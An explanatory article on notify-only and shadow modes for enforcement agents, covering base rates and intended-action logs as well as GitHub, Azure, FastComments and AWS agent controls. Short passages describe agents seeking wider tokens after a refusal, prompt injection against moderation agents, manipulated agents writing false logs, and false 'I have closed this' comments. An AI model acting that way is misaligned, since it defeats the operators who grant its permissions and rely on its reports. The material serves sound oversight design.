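# Notify-only modes for automated enforcement agents

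## What a notify-only mode is and what its log can show

In a notify-only mode, an automated agent judges each live case but cannot act on it. The agent records the enforcement action it would have taken and tells a person, who decides what happens. An enforcement action is any step that restricts or penalises someone or something, such as removing a post, blocking a login or stopping a payment. The agent may be a filter of a few lines or an AI system built on a language model, so long as it applies rules to cases and could enforce them if given permission.

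Forum moderators, network security teams, hospitals, police forces and companies that let AI agents work on their software systems all use some version of a notify-only mode. Some treat it as a trial and plan to let the agent act alone once its record looks good enough, a step known as promotion. Others plan to keep it, because they want a person to make the decision or because the law requires it. In both cases, much of the mode's value comes from its log, which records what the agent would have done and what a person did instead.

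### Three steps in one decision

An agent that removes spam takes three separate steps. It detects a violation, chooses an action (remove the post, hide it, warn the author or suspend the account) and carries that action out. The author of the post experiences a single event, and enforcement products often sell the three steps as a single function. NIST (2007), the US standards institute, described the intrusion detection and prevention systems of the time as tools that identify and stop harmful incidents.

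A wrong block does more harm than a wrong alert, though, because it cuts off somebody's connection instead of taking up a few minutes of an analyst's time. TaoSecurity's *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (2006), a security blog post, pointed out that prevention products apply the same inspection logic as detection products. Vendors had sold prevention as a cure for false positives, which are cases flagged although nobody broke a rule. Many disappointed customers ended up running the products in detect-only mode, where the error rate was the same.

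*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) summarises a framework by Parasuraman and colleagues that divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Each stage has its own level of automation, from 1 (a person decides everything) to 10 (the computer decides everything). A notify-only agent would rate high on the first two stages and lowest on implementation. It would fall somewhere in between on action selection, because it proposes an action that the person is free to change.

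### Four modes and one forum post

For example, a gardening forum might have a rule against advertising. A member asks which pruning shears to buy, and another member replies with a link to a shop. The forum's moderation agent gives the reply a score of 0.93 for advertising, and it is set to remove posts that score above 0.90.

In silent mode, the agent only writes its verdict to a log. The reply stays up, and the moderators work as usual without knowing that the agent flagged it. Weeks later, an analyst can compare the log with the moderators' own decisions.

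In notify-only mode, the agent sends a moderator a message with the reply, the rule and the proposed removal. She opens the thread, sees that the link answers the question, leaves the reply up and notes why. If she had agreed with the agent, she would have removed the reply herself.

In approval mode, the message includes a button she can press to have the agent remove the reply. The agent therefore needs permission to delete posts, and a bug or an intruder could cause deletions she hasn't approved.

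In enforcing mode, the reply disappears within seconds and its author gets an automatic notice. A moderator reviews the case only if the author appeals.

The difference is clearest when the moderator is asleep, because the reply then stays up under notify-only and approval modes but stays down under enforcing mode.

Shadow mode means running an agent on live cases without carrying out its decisions. The term covers both silent and notify-only modes, though usage varies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a new system that logs what it would have done while the existing controller still acts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes an agent working on real inputs with every outside effect blocked. Neither description specifies whether anyone sees the output in time to use it, which changes what the log measures. In silent mode, moderators decide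 without knowing the agent's verdict, so their decisions are an independent check on it. In notify-only mode, they see the verdict before deciding and may be swayed by it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the case deserves.

One system can also use different modes for different actions. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) grades software that helps run space missions. At its second level, the software forecasts risks and devises responses but has no authority to act, which is close to notify-only mode. At the third, it submits plans for the whole mission for human approval but handles its own faults without approval. Similarly, a forum could let its agent remove obvious malware links on its own but only report suspected advertising.

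A notify-only mode cannot prevent harm while its alert waits for a response. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) compares checks that run before an AI agent's action takes effect with checks that read the logs afterwards, which have the same weakness. Checks that read the logs can flag and alert but cannot prevent, so they fail any regulation that requires prevention. If the shop link had led to a phishing page, members would have kept clicking it until the moderator woke up.

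### The intended-action record

An intended-action record is the log entry that states what the agent would have done, to what, under which rule and on what evidence. In notify-only mode, it also needs to record how a person handled the case. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a draft standard for work that people and AI agents share. Its format for a reviewer's correction contains many of the same fields. A full record would contain the following.

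| Field | Later question that it answers |
|---|---|
| Target | Which post, account or payment did the agent flag, and in what version? |
| Proposed action | What would enforcing mode have done? |
| Rule | Which rule did the agent apply, and do the errors cluster under it? |
| Evidence | What did the agent have to go on, and did the person see the same material? |
| Confidence | Do higher scores go with more correct flags? |
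| Agent version | Does this history describe the agent now in use? |
| Time | Did the verdict come before the person's decision, and how long did the person take? |
| Person told | Who was in a position to act? |
| Person's decision | Did the person reject the detection, the proposed action or neither? |
| Reason | Did the person examine the case, and what should change in the rule or the agent? |

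The rule field is useful because an agent's average accuracy can hide large differences between rules. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, checked 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled as harmful. Among the labels that Bluesky applies mostly by machine, they judged all 111 posts under "porn" to be unsafe, but only 80% of those under "graphic-media". An operator with only a pooled figure could not tell which label was ready to move from notify-only to enforcement.

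The same study shows why it matters to record the evidence behind each label. The annotators saw each post without its thread, and they often noted that they needed more context. They agreed with Bluesky's automated labels about 92% of the time for posts that started a thread and 80% for replies. Some of the disagreements may be Bluesky's errors and some the annotators', but nobody can tell which without a record of what each side saw.

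Shahid and colleagues treat confidence as a number that the model reports about itself, and a 0.9 from one model may not mean the same as a 0.9 from another. The number becomes informative once the log shows how many of the flags at 0.9 people upheld, though that record applies to only one version of the agent. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) confine any quality figure to a slice: one policy area, market, language, product surface, model version, enforcement path and time window. They warn that comparing numbers from different slices produces false findings.

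A plain yes or no leaves out most of the information in a person's decision. A moderator who answers no may think that the shop link is fine, or that it is advertising but deserves a warning instead of removal. In the first case the agent's detection needs fixing, and in the second its choice of action does. The draft protocol has an optional flag that makes a similar distinction between refining the agent's decision and replacing it. It also distinguishes a person's explicit refusal to decide from a timeout. In a notify-only log, an alert that nobody opened should never count as a decision to leave the post up.

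Writing reasons is tedious, but a few hundred short notes from moderators would reveal patterns in the agent's false positives and point to a fix. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found one such pattern by reviewing the non-hateful tweets that had scored highest for hate. The most common type was offensive language that attacked no protected group.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

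Two measures describe how well an agent detects violations. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. Recall is the share of real violations that the agent flags. Both vary with the cases the agent reviews, and precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that break the rules.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day and 1% of them, or 1,000, break its rules. The agent catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000.

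| | Breaks the rules | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%. The agent gives the right verdict on 98.9% of all posts, and yet more than half of its flags are wrong. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

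The same agent's precision would fall to about 8% if only one post in 1,000 broke the rules, but it would be 99% on a test set in which half the posts are violations. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision is misleading when the test data contain more violations than real traffic does. This is also a good reason to run an agent in a shadow mode, where cases arrive at the real base rate.

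To reach 90% precision with the recall unchanged, the agent in the example would have to cut its wrong flags from one harmless post in 100 to about one in 1,000. Security researchers have long sought the same tenfold reduction. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection depends on a low false-alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his argument and reports that most machine-learning detectors still raise around one false alarm per 100 harmless events, with a rare exception at one per 1,000.

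Even a low rate of wrongful blocks can mean that many blocks are mistakes. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000 and says the company's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Out of a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent and 999 legitimate ones would be blocked. If the system caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would still hit honest customers. These are Stripe's own rounded figures, so the result is approximate.

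The choice of mode determines who bears the agent's errors. In enforcing mode, the example agent makes 990 wrongful removals a day. In notify-only mode, it instead sends 1,890 cases a day to human reviewers. At two minutes each, these take 63 hours, or a seven-hour day for nine people. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they spend just under four minutes for each wrongful removal avoided. That time is well spent if the agent would otherwise wrongly freeze someone's bank account, but probably not if it would only remove a gardening tip, because the harm is much smaller.

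The calculation also assumes that someone reads every alert. The hate-speech study models a platform where reviewers don't have time to do so. Software ranks the posts, reviewers work down from the top until their hours run out, and coverage is the share of hateful posts that they reach. If the example platform had 30 hours of review a day instead of 63, its moderators would get through 900 alerts. If they picked these at random, they would find about 430 real violations. The platform's recall would then be 43%, even though the agent's would still be 90%. Sorting the queue by score would help if alerts with higher scores were more likely to be real violations.

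### What enforcement hides

An enforcing agent destroys some of the evidence about its own errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as the example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. The court has no such outcome for the defendants the judge jails, and they are not a random group. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test.

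In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk on fraud detection at Stripe, Manapat explains that the company learns a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, often weeks later. Once a model blocks a payment, no dispute can follow. He describes a model that was trained on one year's payments and then used to block new ones. A second model, trained the same way a year later, looked much worse. Manapat says that fraudsters do adapt, but that the drop was too large to explain that way and happened because the first model had changed the data the second one learned from.

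In shadow mode, the fraud model runs without blocking anything. If no other control stops a payment, it goes through, and after about two months Stripe can compare the model's decisions with the disputes. Fraudulent payments go through too, so Manapat's compromise is to enforce most of the time and let a random 5% of the would-be blocks pass. In his invented example, the model would block 100,000 out of a million payments, so 5,000 of these go ahead, and 4,000 of them turn out to be fraud. Precision is therefore about 80%. Each payment let through represents 20 would-be blocks, which implies that 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraud. Another 10,000 frauds had low scores and passed anyway, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

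A better version lets through more of the borderline payments and very few of the near-certain frauds, then weights each payment it let through by the inverse of its chance of passing. This requires logging the score, that chance, the model's intended action and the action the system took. The result is a small intended-action log inside an enforcing system, which an operator could keep running long after promotion.

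Without some such device, an enforcing platform depends on complaints for evidence of its errors. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of successful appeals is a lower bound on wrongful removals, because the platform concedes in each case that the removal was wrong. In their illustration, a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000. If it had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it has missed its target, unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistaken or made for other reasons, such as goodwill. Confirmed user reports likewise give a lower bound on missed violations. But neither count can show that a platform met its target. If 200 of the 990 people wrongly removed each day in the example above won an appeal, the appeals would show only that the error rate was at least about 11%, when it was actually 52%. Notify-only mode produces a human verdict on every reviewed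 flag, whether or not the author would have complained.

The problem is worst when a rule depends on what happens next. Once an agent blocks a payment, nobody can find out whether it would have been disputed. By contrast, a moderator can reread a removed post and judge whether it was advertising, as long as the platform kept a copy.

For rules of that second kind, notify-only mode solves less than it seems to, because the person's decision also determines which outcomes can be observed. If an analyst overrules the agent and lets a payment through, the outcome tests the agent's verdict, but if she agrees and blocks it, the log shows only that the two agreed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a related problem in small loans. Repayment data showed who was right when loan officers approved an applicant whom the AI would have refused,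 but there was no such data when they refused an applicant whom the AI would have approved. He was commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who prove that such data can only bound the difference in quality between the human decisions and the AI's. In the simplest case, the gap between the two bounds is (1 + c) × the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the AI would have approved, where c is the loss from a wrong refusal relative to that from a wrong approval. If that share is 10% and both errors carry a loss of 1, the gap is 0.2 per applicant, however many applicants the lender studies.

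### Blind spots of a shadow log

Alerts cover only the cases that the agent flags. In the example, the 100 missed violations are among the 98,110 posts it did not flag, which moderators have no reason to open. A random sample of 1,000 of these posts would contain about one violation. To find ten, moderators would have to read about 9,800 posts, which would take 327 hours. This workload helps explain why operators tend to know their precision but can only guess at their recall.

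Precision and recall can be far apart, as they were on Bluesky. Singh and colleagues found a precision of 0.837 among posts that already carried a label. They then read 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network and judged 27 to be unsafe. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27, a recall of 0.222. With so few cases the estimate is uncertain (a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 0.11 to 0.41), but even the upper end is far below the measured precision.

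Recording scores for unflagged cases makes missed cases easier to find. The same researchers picked out 336 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and found 36 that were unsafe but had been missed by both Bluesky and a rerun of its published rules. In 22 of these, the image classifier detected the problem but scored it below the threshold. In the other 14, it gave high scores to categories that the rules ignored. An operator who logged only flags would have no record of either group.

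Reviewers can also be wrong, sometimes in the same way as the agent. Shahid and colleagues caution against assuming that a person's correction is right, since reviewers may be rushed, biased or inconsistent. If the agent and the moderators learned the rule from the same faulty guideline, they will agree with each other, and their shared mistakes will look like correct decisions in the log.

A shadow log also doesn't contain the later effects of an action that nobody took. It can show that the agent would have suspended 40 accounts, but not whether their owners would then have calmed down, left or come back under new names. To find out, an operator has to carry out some suspensions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore places a small live deployment between shadow mode and full release.

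People who break rules on purpose also change their behavior once the rules are enforced. A spammer whose posts stay up has no reason to reword them, so a trial in shadow mode measures the agent against spam that wasn't written to evade it. In notify-only mode, moderators remove some of the posts, so spammers have some reason to adapt, but they adapt more slowly than they would if an agent removed everything within seconds. Shadow mode is therefore likely to overstate the agent's recall for spam, fraud and intrusion, and to overstate it less for rules that people mostly break by accident.

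### Errors, trust and answerability

Three questions help judge whether a notify-only mode has served its purpose. The first is whether it exposes errors. Even with a complete log, someone has to compare the agent's verdicts with better information, sample the cases it passed over, and change the rule or the agent when the comparison reveals errors. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for introducing AI agents in smaller companies, predicts that a shadow period will reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, false escalations and correction work that employees had been doing unnoticed.

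The second is whether the mode produces trust that matches the agent's reliability. In the worked example, 48% of the flags are right, so careful moderators should uphold about 48% of them. If they uphold 95%, they remove nearly 1,800 posts a day, almost 900 of which broke no rule, and they have spent 63 hours on review to get roughly the same result as enforcing mode. If they uphold 5%, they have probably stopped reading the flags, as people do when most alerts are false.

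A notify-only mode's log can name the moderator who approved a removal, but the name alone does not show that she can fairly be held responsible for it. If nine moderators share the reviews and uphold 95% of the flags, each approves about 100 wrongful removals a day. A moderator who has two minutes per case, cannot see the thread and must meet a target may have little chance to decide otherwise. To be fairly held responsible, she needs the evidence, time and authority to reject a flag, and someone above her must be responsible for whether she has them.

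## AI agents that lack the right to act: GitHub Agentic Workflows and Azure SRE Agent

A language model produces only text, so an AI agent built on one can act only through other software. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "close issue 412 as a duplicate". A separate program sends the request to the relevant service with an access token, and the service carries it out only if the token allows it.

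An operator can therefore put an agent into notify-only mode by changing what happens to its calls, while leaving the model unchanged. Three products control those calls in different ways. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents that do chores in software projects. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud services (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running). FastComments supplies comment sections to websites and offers agents that moderate them. The evidence on all three comes from their makers' documentation, which describes how the products are designed but doesn't show how well they work. It gives no figures for how many wrong actions reviewers caught or how carefully they looked.

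### When the service refuses

If the agent's token only allows reading, a call to close issue 412 returns an error, which the surrounding program adds to the model's context, the text that the model works from. In its next step, the model might report the problem and stop, repeat the call, or look for a way around the restriction, for instance by searching the machine for a token with wider rights. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which explains the security design of Agentic Workflows, describes agents as having "a surprisingly deep toolbox of tricks" for completing their tasks.

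Simply refusing an action also leaves a poor record. The service's log may show that something tried to close an issue but not why, and no one is notified unless the operator has set up an alert for such errors.

In other designs, the agent can ask to use a person's permissions temporarily, propose the action and wait for approval, or record the intended action and stop after notifying someone.

| Design | Who carries out the action | If nobody responds | What the log can contain |
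|---|---|---|---|
| The call fails | Nobody | The agent may try another route | An error |
| Borrowed permission | The agent, with a person's rights | The action waits | The request and who granted it |
| Approval | The agent or its platform, with rights of its own | The action waits | The proposal and who approved it |
| Record, notify, stop | A person, by hand | The alert waits, but the agent has finished | The intended action, and the person's decision if someone enters it |

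With borrowed permission or approval, one careless click is enough for a wrong action to take effect. In notify-only mode, the maintainer has to open issue 412 and close it herself, so she at least sees it. That takes a few seconds for one issue but much of an afternoon for 200 spam comments. Approval mode also records her decision through the click, whereas a maintainer who closes an issue by hand may never note whether she agreed with the agent.

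### GitHub's staged mode

GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows as a public preview in June. A maintainer describes a task in ordinary language, such as sorting new bug reports or finding out why a test failed, and GitHub turns the description into an automated job. The agent in that job has read-only permissions by default.

It can still request changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets out the route that a request takes:

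1. The agent calls a tool, such as the one for creating an issue.
2. A gateway checks the format of the call and adds it to a file. The gateway has no access to GitHub's systems.
3. The agent's job passes the file to a separate job, which has permission to write.
4. The second job enforces limits, removes unsafe content, checks that the request concerns a permitted repository (a project's store of code and issues) and only then makes the change.

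The agent never holds the token that makes the change. If it requests five new issues when the maintainer allowed three, the second job rejects all five. A moderation platform could use the same rule to stop a faulty filter that suddenly proposed hundreds of bans.

The draft also covers runs that produce nothing. An agent can file a missing-tool report if it lacks a tool, or an incomplete report if a fault prevented it from doing its task. An incomplete report marks the run as a failure even if the agent exited normally. Operators cannot switch off either report. Without them, an empty log could mean either that the agent found no violations or that it could not check for them.

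GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a mode in which the workflow runs on a real event and the model completes its analysis, but the second job skips every write and puts a preview on the run's summary page. The preview of a new issue contains its title, text, labels and assignees, and the preview of a code change includes the changed lines. GitHub suggests reading the previews, adjusting the instructions and repeating until the output looks right.

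The preview gives a maintainer most of an intended-action record, but if nobody opens the summary page to read it, staged mode is effectively a silent mode. A maintainer can get closer to notify-only by staging one kind of output and leaving another live. For example, with comments live and issue closing staged, the agent could post a comment recommending that someone close issue 412, but any attempt to close it would produce only a preview.

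When some outputs are live and others are staged, the agent might post "I have closed this as a duplicate" under an issue that is still open. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes an optional safeguard in which the agent makes one action depend on another. If the comment depends on the closure, it won't appear, because a staged action doesn't count as a success. If the agent leaves out the dependency, the false comment is posted.

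Staged mode lets a maintainer see bad judgement, such as when the agent chooses the wrong issue, misreads a bug report or writes something rude. Staged mode reveals much less about whether the action would have worked. For example, GitHub's connection to Jira, a separate issue tracker, produces staged previews without needing credentials or contacting Jira, so the previews could look correct even if the Jira token had expired.

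Withholding an action also distorts later runs. If a workflow checks for an existing issue before opening a new one, it will find none in staged mode because the previous run didn't create it. The workflow may then propose the same issue every morning, and the maintainer may conclude that the agent repeats itself, even though an enforcing agent would have stopped after the first day.

GitHub's built-in outputs all support staging, but a maintainer who writes a custom one, say to send messages to a chat channel, also has to write the check for staged mode. If she leaves it out, the messages will presumably go out during the trial.

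### Testing the write on a stand-in

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends giving a workflow more autonomy in four steps: report-only, staged mode, shadow evaluation and direct writes. In shadow evaluation, the workflow carries out its decisions on a temporary repository that nobody depends on, so it is not a shadow mode despite its name.

GitHub recommends staged mode when the main risk is a poor decision, and shadow evaluation when the write itself needs testing.

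| Error | Staged mode | Shadow evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong issue to close | Visible in the preview | Visible in the result |
| The token has expired or lacks a right | Can miss it | Finds it if the test uses the same kind of token |
| Two runs at the same moment open duplicate issues | Misses it | Can find it |
| A user objects to the closure | Misses it | Misses it |
| The agent overlooks a duplicate | Misses it unless someone checks the other issues | The same |

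The temporary repository also has to resemble the real one. If its protection rules are looser, it will accept changes that the real one would refuse, and the test will pass for the wrong reason.

GitHub's guide also advises teams to log the agent's prediction when the agent makes it, instead of reconstructing it later from other logs. It warns against treating every later edit as a correction, and recommends recording who made the edit, whether that was a person or a program, and whether the team trusts that source. For example, if the agent proposed the label "bug" and a clean-up script removed all labels that night, a careless comparison would count the removal as a human rejecting the agent's decision.

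### Azure SRE Agent's run modes

An agent managing cloud services works under more time pressure, since customers may already be unable to use a failing service. Microsoft's *Run Modes* gives the example of a web application slowed by a memory shortage. In review mode, the agent reports the cause, proposes restarting the application, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and shows Approve and Deny buttons. Only the agent's administrators can approve. In autonomous mode, the agent restarts the application and reports that it has done so.

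In review mode, the agent needs approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. It can send emails, post to Teams (Microsoft's chat service) and query outside data without asking, unless the operator sets separate rules for those tools. With review mode alone, the agent could email customers about an outage without the operator's approval.

The run mode determines whether the agent asks before acting, and its permissions determine what it can reach. In an older version of the same documentation, Microsoft describes how the two combine when the agent tries to change something. An autonomous agent with permission acts at once. One without permission asks a user for temporary access and then acts on that user's behalf. In review mode, an agent with permission asks for consent and then acts, while one without permission asks for consent and then, separately, for temporary access. Even a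 read-only operation triggers the access request if the agent lacks permission for it.

An agent without write permission can still ask to borrow an engineer's, so removing the permission does not by itself produce a notify-only mode. A tired engineer at three in the morning has every reason to say yes. The arrangement does ensure that the agent has no standing right to restart things and that somebody must agree each time it borrows permission. But it also blurs responsibility, because the engineer may think she is unblocking an investigation when she is authorising a restart under her own name.

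A team that wanted notify-only behavior could use Microsoft's tool rules to deny the agent operations that change infrastructure but still let it post its recommendation to Teams. An engineer would then do the restart herself.

The two versions of the documentation give different defaults. In the older one, incident response plans start in review mode, and no plan can have more autonomy than the agent's global setting allows. In the newer one, these plans start in autonomous mode, and the global setting, which still defaults to review, applies only to plans without their own mode. Both versions recommend review mode for production incidents, but a team that relied on the global setting could have an agent restarting production systems without approval. Teams can guard against this by checking each plan's mode.

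Both versions advise starting in review mode, observing the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switching to autonomous mode for the kinds of case that the team always approves. The advice is sensible in asking for evidence on each kind of case separately. But a period of weeks says little about how much evidence there will be. If a particular memory fault occurs once a week, the team will see at most four proposals. Suppose the agent got all of them right. For *n* correct proposals out of *n*, and assuming the cases are independent, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

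1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With four proposals that is 53%. With 20 it is 14%, and the team would need about 300 to get it down to 1%. Deleting a database would need such strong evidence, but a restart that causes a minute of downtime may not.

Proposals that are always approved may also still be wrong, since engineers who have stopped reading them will approve them all. Even a careful engineer who approves a restart can see that memory use returned to normal, but not whether it would have recovered anyway. A better test would be for her to write down her own diagnosis before opening the agent's, at least for a sample of incidents.

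### FastComments and the power to ban

Banning a commenter is an enforcement action, unlike restarting an application. *AI Agents*, FastComments' guide to its moderation product, describes agents that run when something happens, such as a new comment or a third user complaint about an old one. The model receives the comment, the site's guidelines and, if the operator chooses, the author's history, and then calls tools. The ready-made Moderator agent has four tools, which let it approve a comment, mark it as spam, warn the author or ban the author.

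For each tool, the operator sets whether the agent can use it freely, use it only after a person approves, or not use it at all. The model must give a justification of one or two sentences and a confidence score between 0 and 1 with every recorded action. Because the model generates both, neither establishes that the decision was right.

FastComments offers a dry run, and every new agent starts in it. The agent responds to live comments and chooses its actions, but the platform carries none of them out. FastComments recommends running the Moderator agent this way for at least a week. Moderators have to visit a run history page to see the log. FastComments can also send each run's results, marked as a dry run, to an outside system, so an operator could turn the dry run into a notify-only mode by forwarding the proposed actions to the moderators' chat channel.

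The operator can also run the agent on comments from the past 90 days and compare its verdicts with what happened to those comments. As in silent mode, the comparison avoids automation bias, but a person still has to read the disagreements. If the agent would have removed a comment that is still up, the agent may be wrong, or the comment may be spam that nobody noticed.

The dry run probably tests warnings better than bans. FastComments instructs its agents to warn first and ban only people who offend again. An agent checks a shared memory for earlier warnings, but the platform writes nothing to that memory during a dry run. If a commenter insults someone on Monday and again on Thursday, the agent proposes a warning on Monday, finds no record of it on Thursday, and probably proposes another. An operator could watch for weeks, see hardly any proposed bans, and learn only after the dry run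 ends how readily the agent bans people.

Some comments are also missing from the history. If the agent reaches its spending limit, which applies in dry runs too, the platform skips further comments and counts them on a different page. An operator who assumes the agent cleared every comment without an entry will overestimate how much it reviewed.

FastComments removes forbidden tools from the list it gives the model, so an agent that is forbidden to ban users cannot request a ban. This is safe, but it means the log has no proposed bans to assess. A notify-only mode must let the agent request actions that it cannot carry out, as GitHub's staged mode and FastComments' dry run do.

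The approval queue provides better accountability than dry runs because it records who decided, when they decided and whether the action then succeeded. FastComments describes no way to mark a dry-run action as right or wrong. Undecided requests expire after 90 days without taking effect. FastComments also deletes individual run records after 90 days, so an operator who expects a banned user to complain later should keep a copy.

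### An instruction and a withheld permission

The rule about warning people before banning them is only an instruction, given to the model as text in the same context as the comments under review. The model usually follows it, but a commenter can write text intended to override it, an attack known as prompt injection. FastComments puts markers around users' text and instructs the model not to obey anything inside them, but that instruction could fail in the same way.

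A withheld permission is enforced outside the model, by ordinary code that checks each call the model produces and refuses forbidden actions, whatever led the model to request them. FastComments uses this stronger method for the harshest options. Its servers refuse any request to delete all of a user's comments or to ban an IP address unless the operator has switched that option on. In the EU, they also hold every ban until a person approves it, which FastComments says Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires. The company explains that it doesn't rely on the model's instructions for legal compliance because a misbehaving model can ignore them. GitHub likewise designed Agentic Workflows assuming that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't.

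An instruction to "only report, never act" does not reliably keep an agent with a working token in notify-only mode. If the agent takes no action during a month's trial, it followed the instruction on that month's cases, but it could still act on the next one.

Withholding a permission prevents only the actions that somebody thought to block. An agent that cannot write to a repository could still read a password there and send it to an outside website, so GitHub also keeps passwords out of the agent's reach and filters its internet traffic. Permission checks also don't improve the agent's judgement. GitHub's draft specification acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content while staying within every limit.

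A manipulated agent that keeps its own log can write a false one. GitHub records network traffic at the firewall and tool calls at the gateway, both outside the agent, so an investigator can compare the agent's stated reasons with the calls it made. The compiled workflow, which sets each job's permissions, goes into version control. If an agent had a token it should not have had, the file's history should show who changed the permissions and when.

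## Log-only rules over AI agents: Amazon's policy gateway and a 2026 shadow run

Permission to use a tool is often too coarse a control. A shop may want its customer-service agent to refund $450 but not $4,500, though both refunds go through the same tool. The shop can put a second program between the agent and its tools to check each call against rules. That program is also an automated enforcer, and its rules can be wrong, so the shop may want to run them in shadow mode first.

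### How AgentCore decides on a tool call

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running AI agents. One of them, Policy, became generally available in March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its policy engine sits at a gateway between the agents and their tools and checks each call against the operator's rules, or policies. The engine runs outside the agent's code, so text that manipulates the agent doesn't change the rules.

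A permit policy allows the calls that meet its conditions, and a forbid policy refuses them. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a permit for refunds under $500. The engine decides on each call as follows:

1. If any forbid policy matches, the engine refuses the call ("forbid wins").
2. If no forbid policy matches and at least one permit does, it allows the call.
3. If no policy matches, it refuses the call ("default deny").

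With only the example permit in force, a $450 refund goes through and a $700 refund fails, even though no policy forbids it. Under the forbid-wins rule, no number of permits can override a ban. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an unconditional forbid policy that works as an emergency stop for every tool.

### Active and log-only policies side by side

An operator can set each policy to active or log-only. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the engine evaluates both kinds on every call but decides using only the active ones. It writes the log-only results to traces and metrics. AWS guarantees that log-only policies don't change the decision on any call. If they did, a single faulty ban could block legitimate calls under forbid-wins, and a faulty permit could allow calls that default-deny would have stopped.

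For each log-only policy, the engine records whether the policy matched the call and whether activating it would have changed the decision. AWS calls such a change a decision flip. Suppose the shop keeps its active permit for refunds under $500 and tests two log-only policies.

| Refund | Decision in force | Trial ban on refunds above $300 | Trial permit for refunds under $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
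| $200 | Allow | No match | Match, no flip |
| $450 | Allow | Match, flip to refuse | Match, no flip |
| $700 | Refuse | Match, no flip | Match, flip to allow |
| $1,500 | Refuse | Match, no flip | No match |

AWS treats the flip count as the main signal for promotion. If it stays at zero, promoting the policy will not block current traffic. But the engine tests each trial policy alongside the active ones only, so the counts are valid for one promotion at a time. If the shop promoted both policies, the engine would still refuse the $700 refund, because the ban would override the new permit.

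A test of a stricter limit can also show no flips. If the shop wanted to lower its limit to $300, it might test a new permit for refunds under $300. That permit would never flip a decision, since the old one already allows the same refunds. The change would come from removing the old permit, which log-only mode doesn't simulate. Writing the new limit as a ban, as in the table, makes the flips show up.

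The whole engine also has a log-only setting, in which the gateway acts on none of the engine's decisions. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises operators to test this way before they enforce anything. The setting suits a new installation, because default-deny would otherwise refuse any call the operator forgot to permit. An operator who switches the whole engine to log-only to test one policy also stops enforcing all the others. If the operator instead makes every policy log-only but leaves the engine enforcing, the gateway would block all calls, because no active permit remains.

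Log-only mode is a silent mode, since the call goes through before anyone sees the result. A flip means that the trial policy's decision differs from that of the active policies, but the log doesn't include a person's verdict, so someone still has to work out which decision was right. The number of flips may also differ from the number of refusals after promotion, because a refused agent might repeat the call or try another route.

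### Choosing a threshold from the log

In June, AWS began letting policies use its guardrails, classifiers that score text for things such as harmful content (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). The operator must choose the score at which the policy refuses a call. In its guide to log-only mode, AWS gives the example of a trial policy that forbids violent content scoring above 0.7, and advises collecting scores from days or weeks of real traffic. Operators can then calculate precision and recall at each possible threshold if they have labelled examples. Otherwise, they can read samples from the high scores (0.8 to 1), the low scores (0 to 0.2) and the uncertain middle (0.4 to 0.7).

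Those samples need weighting by the number of calls in each range. Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 calls score below 0.2, and a reviewer who reads 100 of these finds one that the policy should have stopped. Very roughly, this implies 900 such calls in that range. Recall could then be poor even if every high score in the sample was correct.

In AWS's example, the operator lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 and promotes the policy in the same command. Calls that score between 0.65 and 0.7 never matched the trial policy, so its flip count leaves them out. Running the policy in log-only mode at the new threshold for a few more days before promoting it would be safer. AWS also says in one place that the score metric covers every request and in another that it covers only requests that matched. If it covers only matches, a trial at 0.7 gives no information about lower thresholds, and the operator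 should start with a much lower one.

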